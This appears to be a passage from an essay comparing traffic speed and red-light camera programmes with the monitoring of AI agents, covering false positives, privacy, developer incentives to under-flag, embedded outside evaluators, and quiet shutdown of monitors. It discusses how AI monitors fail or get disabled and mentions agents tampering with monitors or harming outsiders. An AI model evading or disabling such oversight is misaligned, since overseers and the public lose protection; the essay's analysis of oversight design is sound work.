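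Majority support did not protect the programme, perhaps because its opponents had more reason to act than its supporters. Drivers know about every ticket they get, but nobody can tell which child a camera saved from being hit. Even a supporter of the camera, Faraz Gholizadeh, co-chair of the residents' group Safe Parkside, complained that the city had built none of the improvements it promised after a safety study five years earlier. This helped the city's critics, because people more readily believe that a city wants the money when it keeps collecting fines on a street it has said it will redesign.

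### Texas and Sweden

Texas banned red-light cameras statewide in 2019, nine years after Houston's voters rejected theirs. Cities could keep some running until existing contracts expired. Opponents there objected mainly on due process grounds, because cities fined a vehicle's owner without proving who had been driving. The safety case was also weaker than Toronto's, since red-light cameras can increase rear-end crashes. CityLab's *Why Red Light Cameras Have Big Safety Benefits But Little Support* attributes the cameras' unpopularity to those crashes and to corruption.

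Sweden has kept broad public support while expanding to more than 2,000 speed cameras. Its authorities call them traffic safety cameras, put signs in front of them and switch each one on only part of the time. Fines go to the national treasury, so neither the road authority nor the local council gains from a ticket. Sweden penalises the driver, not the car's owner, and accepts that many drivers will escape because they can't be identified from the picture. *Speed cameras in Sweden and Victoria, Australia* (Belin et al., 2010) describes Sweden's programme as built on the assumption that most drivers want to be safe, and Victoria's as relying more on the threat of punishment.

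Three places are too few to establish what makes a programme last, and Swedes may trust their government more. But the strength of the safety evidence does not explain the difference, because Toronto had good evidence and still lost its cameras. Sweden gave its critics much less reason to suspect that the cameras were meant to make money.

### Fines and vendors' fees

The City of Toronto denied that its fines were meant to raise revenue. It offered to switch the cameras off at night and at weekends, which by its own figures would have cut their operating hours by 58% and fines by $24.3 million a year, including a surcharge for a provincial victims' fund. The offer is some evidence that safety came first, though the city made it when it was about to lose the fines altogether.

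Revenue can create a bad incentive even if nobody set out to make money. A successful camera records fewer violations each year, as New York's did, and brings in less money. If a city relies on the fines, better driving leaves its budget short. Sending the money to another level of government, as Sweden does, removes this problem, but the city must then pay for the cameras from other funds.

Paying a vendor for each ticket adds a second incentive to approve doubtful pictures. Suppose a vendor earns $15 a ticket and screens 1,000 doubtful pictures, of which 400 show real violations. It earns $6,000 if it passes only those 400, and up to $15,000 if it passes all 1,000, depending on how many the police reject. Maryland banned such contracts in 2014, after Baltimore's camera scandal. A flat fee is the usual remedy, but it doesn't prevent corruption in awarding the contract. In Chicago, a city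 official went to prison for taking bribes from the company that supplied the red-light cameras.

### Unequal burden in Chicago

Between 2015 and 2019, Chicago households in majority-Black and majority-Hispanic ZIP codes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas, according to ProPublica's *Chicago's "Race-Neutral" Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* (Hopkins and Sanchez, 2022). Officials could fairly call the cameras neutral because they apply the same rule to everyone, but the roads they monitor differ. The speed cameras that issued the most tickets were mainly on four-lane roads, which encourage speeding, while those that issued the fewest were mainly on two-lane streets.

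The same fine also costs a poor household more. A $100 ticket in Chicago doubles if the owner does not pay on time, and a 22% collection fee then brings it to $244.

In *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, Sutton and Tilahun (2022), of the University of Illinois Chicago, found a similar imbalance. They also found that speed cameras reduced injury crashes by 12%, and fatal and severe ones by 15%, though some cameras did much better than others. Removing every camera would therefore end the unequal fines but lead to more injuries, some of them in the same neighbourhoods. A city can instead remove the cameras that do little good, narrow the roads and reduce fines for low-income drivers. Chicago introduced these reduced fines in 2022.

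An AI monitor could also apply the same rule to everyone and still burden some people more than others. Security researchers are one example, because their legitimate work looks like an attack. A company should compare false positive rates across teams and types of work, since a low average can hide a group whose agents the monitor often interrupts by mistake.

### Records of people who did nothing wrong

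An average-speed system has to record every car's plate at the first camera, before the car's average speed can be calculated, whereas a fixed speed camera can record only the cars that exceed its threshold. In March 2019, a court in Hanover, Germany, stopped an average-speed system because no law allowed the police to record the plates of innocent drivers. The state of Lower Saxony then passed a law permitting this, and the system restarted that summer.

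The usual safeguard is to delete the record as soon as the second camera shows that the driver kept to the limit. This answers most of the objection if drivers believe the records are deleted and no later government keeps the data for another purpose.

Monitors that follow an agent's whole trajectory have the same drawback, but worse, because they read everything, including any private messages or unreleased plans the agent handled. This reveals much more than a plate and a time. A company would also find it harder to promise quick deletion, because it may need old trajectories to investigate an incident it discovers months later. It could keep flagged runs and a small random sample, and delete the rest after a fixed period.

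### Rules once applied with discretion

A police officer can let a driver off with a warning, but a camera tickets everyone above its threshold. Toronto's cameras enforced school-zone limits around the clock, so a driver could get a ticket at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when no children were around. In 2021, Chicago lowered its speed cameras' threshold from 10 mph over the limit to 6 mph over, and began fining drivers whom few officers would have stopped.

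The case for strict enforcement is that discretion can be unfair too, because an officer who decides whom to let off may favour some drivers over others, which a camera cannot do. But strict enforcement works only if people accept the rule as written, and many speed limits lasted for decades because nobody enforced them to the letter.

Companies often tolerate breaches of their own rules. Suppose a policy forbids copying customer data to a test machine, but engineers do it every week with their manager's knowledge because the test data is useless. A monitor would flag an agent each time it did the same. The company would then have to supply better test data, change the policy or tell staff that it will now enforce it. If it does none of these, staff will reasonably blame the monitor.

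### Whose consent an AI monitor needs

Employees and customers whose work a monitor reads are in much the same position as drivers. They are interrupted and lose privacy, and they can switch to unmonitored tools. They are more likely to accept a monitor if they know what it reads, who sees the flags and whether a flag can affect their careers.

Firms that deploy agents are both enforcers and subjects of monitoring. A firm may want a monitor to watch its staff's agents but object when the agent's developer wants to read the same trajectories, which may contain trade secrets. Unlike a motorist, a firm that objects to being monitored can switch to another developer.

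The public resembles the pedestrians on Parkside Drive. People outside the company may suffer if an agent deletes their records or attacks their systems, but they have no contract with the developer and no say in how strict the monitor is. If companies seek consent only from users and customers, they will hear far more about false positives than about missed violations.

### A developer that grades its own monitor

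A city that keeps the fines from its traffic cameras gains from issuing too many tickets. In AI monitoring, the financial incentive usually runs the other way. A developer that sells both the agent and its monitor may gain from too few flags, since every interruption annoys a customer and every confirmed violation makes the agent look worse.

The earlier blocking example shows how large this effect could be. A mistaken block cost $200 and a missed violation cost $10,000, so the threshold was about 2%. Suppose the developer bears the full cost of a mistaken block, through lost sales, but only a tenth of the harm from a missed violation, because the rest falls on other people. The best threshold for the developer is then 200 / (200 + 1,000), or about 17%. The developer would allow an action with a 10% chance of being a violation, although blocking it would be better overall. Lawsuits and damage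 to the developer's reputation would bring the threshold back down.

The developer also usually measures how well the monitor works and decides which results to publish. Outsiders are then like Baltimore's drivers, who could not check the error rate officials announced while an audit with very different findings stayed secret.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see that information and report their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic began in October with METR. OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as described in *Our first phase of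 embedded assessments*.

The table compares three of these arrangements. It draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
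|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories, and decides what falls into those categories | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
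| Other limits on publication | No veto over findings | No results on models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

These terms are better than some earlier ones. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol before publication (METR, 2026). Transluce, by contrast, has editorial control of its report, accepts no payment from OpenAI, and will say publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

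The results of METR's first assessment under high access show both the value and the limits of such arrangements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with a veto might well have blocked that second finding. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the redacted evidence themselves.

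Redactions are hard to avoid because facts that matter for safety can also be useful to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators publish, and that the labs and evaluators discussed having lab employees observe the visiting teams. The companies also choose who evaluates them.

OpenAI's version gives evaluators less access than the company promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded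 Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators had poor access, few resources or little influence on decisions.

Funding is a further difficulty because Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but an investment of this size gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. This is rather like letting a camera vendor choose and pay the technician who certifies its cameras.

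*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a broader case against these arrangements. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR could hire more people and tighten its rules on conflicts of interest, but only a law or a binding contract could give it a right of access. Until then, its main protection is that people would notice if Anthropic ended its access.

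None of this yet provides an independent error rate for a monitor in daily use. Anthropic's first assessment looked at how much AI speeds up its research, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which would address the complaint about self-grading much more directly, especially if METR can publish how many violations the monitors missed.

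Even a good independent evaluation may not persuade people. A children's hospital evaluated Toronto's cameras, and the premier still told the public that they didn't work.

### Agents do not vote

Legitimacy matters less in some respects for AI monitors than for traffic cameras, because agents do not vote, complain to politicians or cut down cameras. A developer doesn't need an agent's consent to block its actions, and can use access controls to stop it from tampering with the monitor. Training a model to agree with a rule is a safety measure rather than a way to gain its consent, since it may improve the model's behaviour when nobody is watching.

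Toronto kept putting the Parkside Drive camera back up after vandals took it down, until a provincial government with its own political interests ended the camera programme for good. People with comparable power over an AI monitor have interests too. A developer with a deadline may give an agent standing permission to run almost anything, as many Claude Code users have done. A manager may turn the monitor off because staff complain about interruptions, or an executive may do so because a competitor's agent works faster without one.

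AI companies can also shut down monitoring quietly. Ontario had to pass a law to stop its cameras, so the public knew when they would stop, and city staff could measure what happened next. A company may need only to change a setting, and the people put at risk may never find out. The company could guard against this by requiring a second person to approve any shutdown and by notifying its outside evaluators within a day. Those evaluators would also need the right to tell the public.
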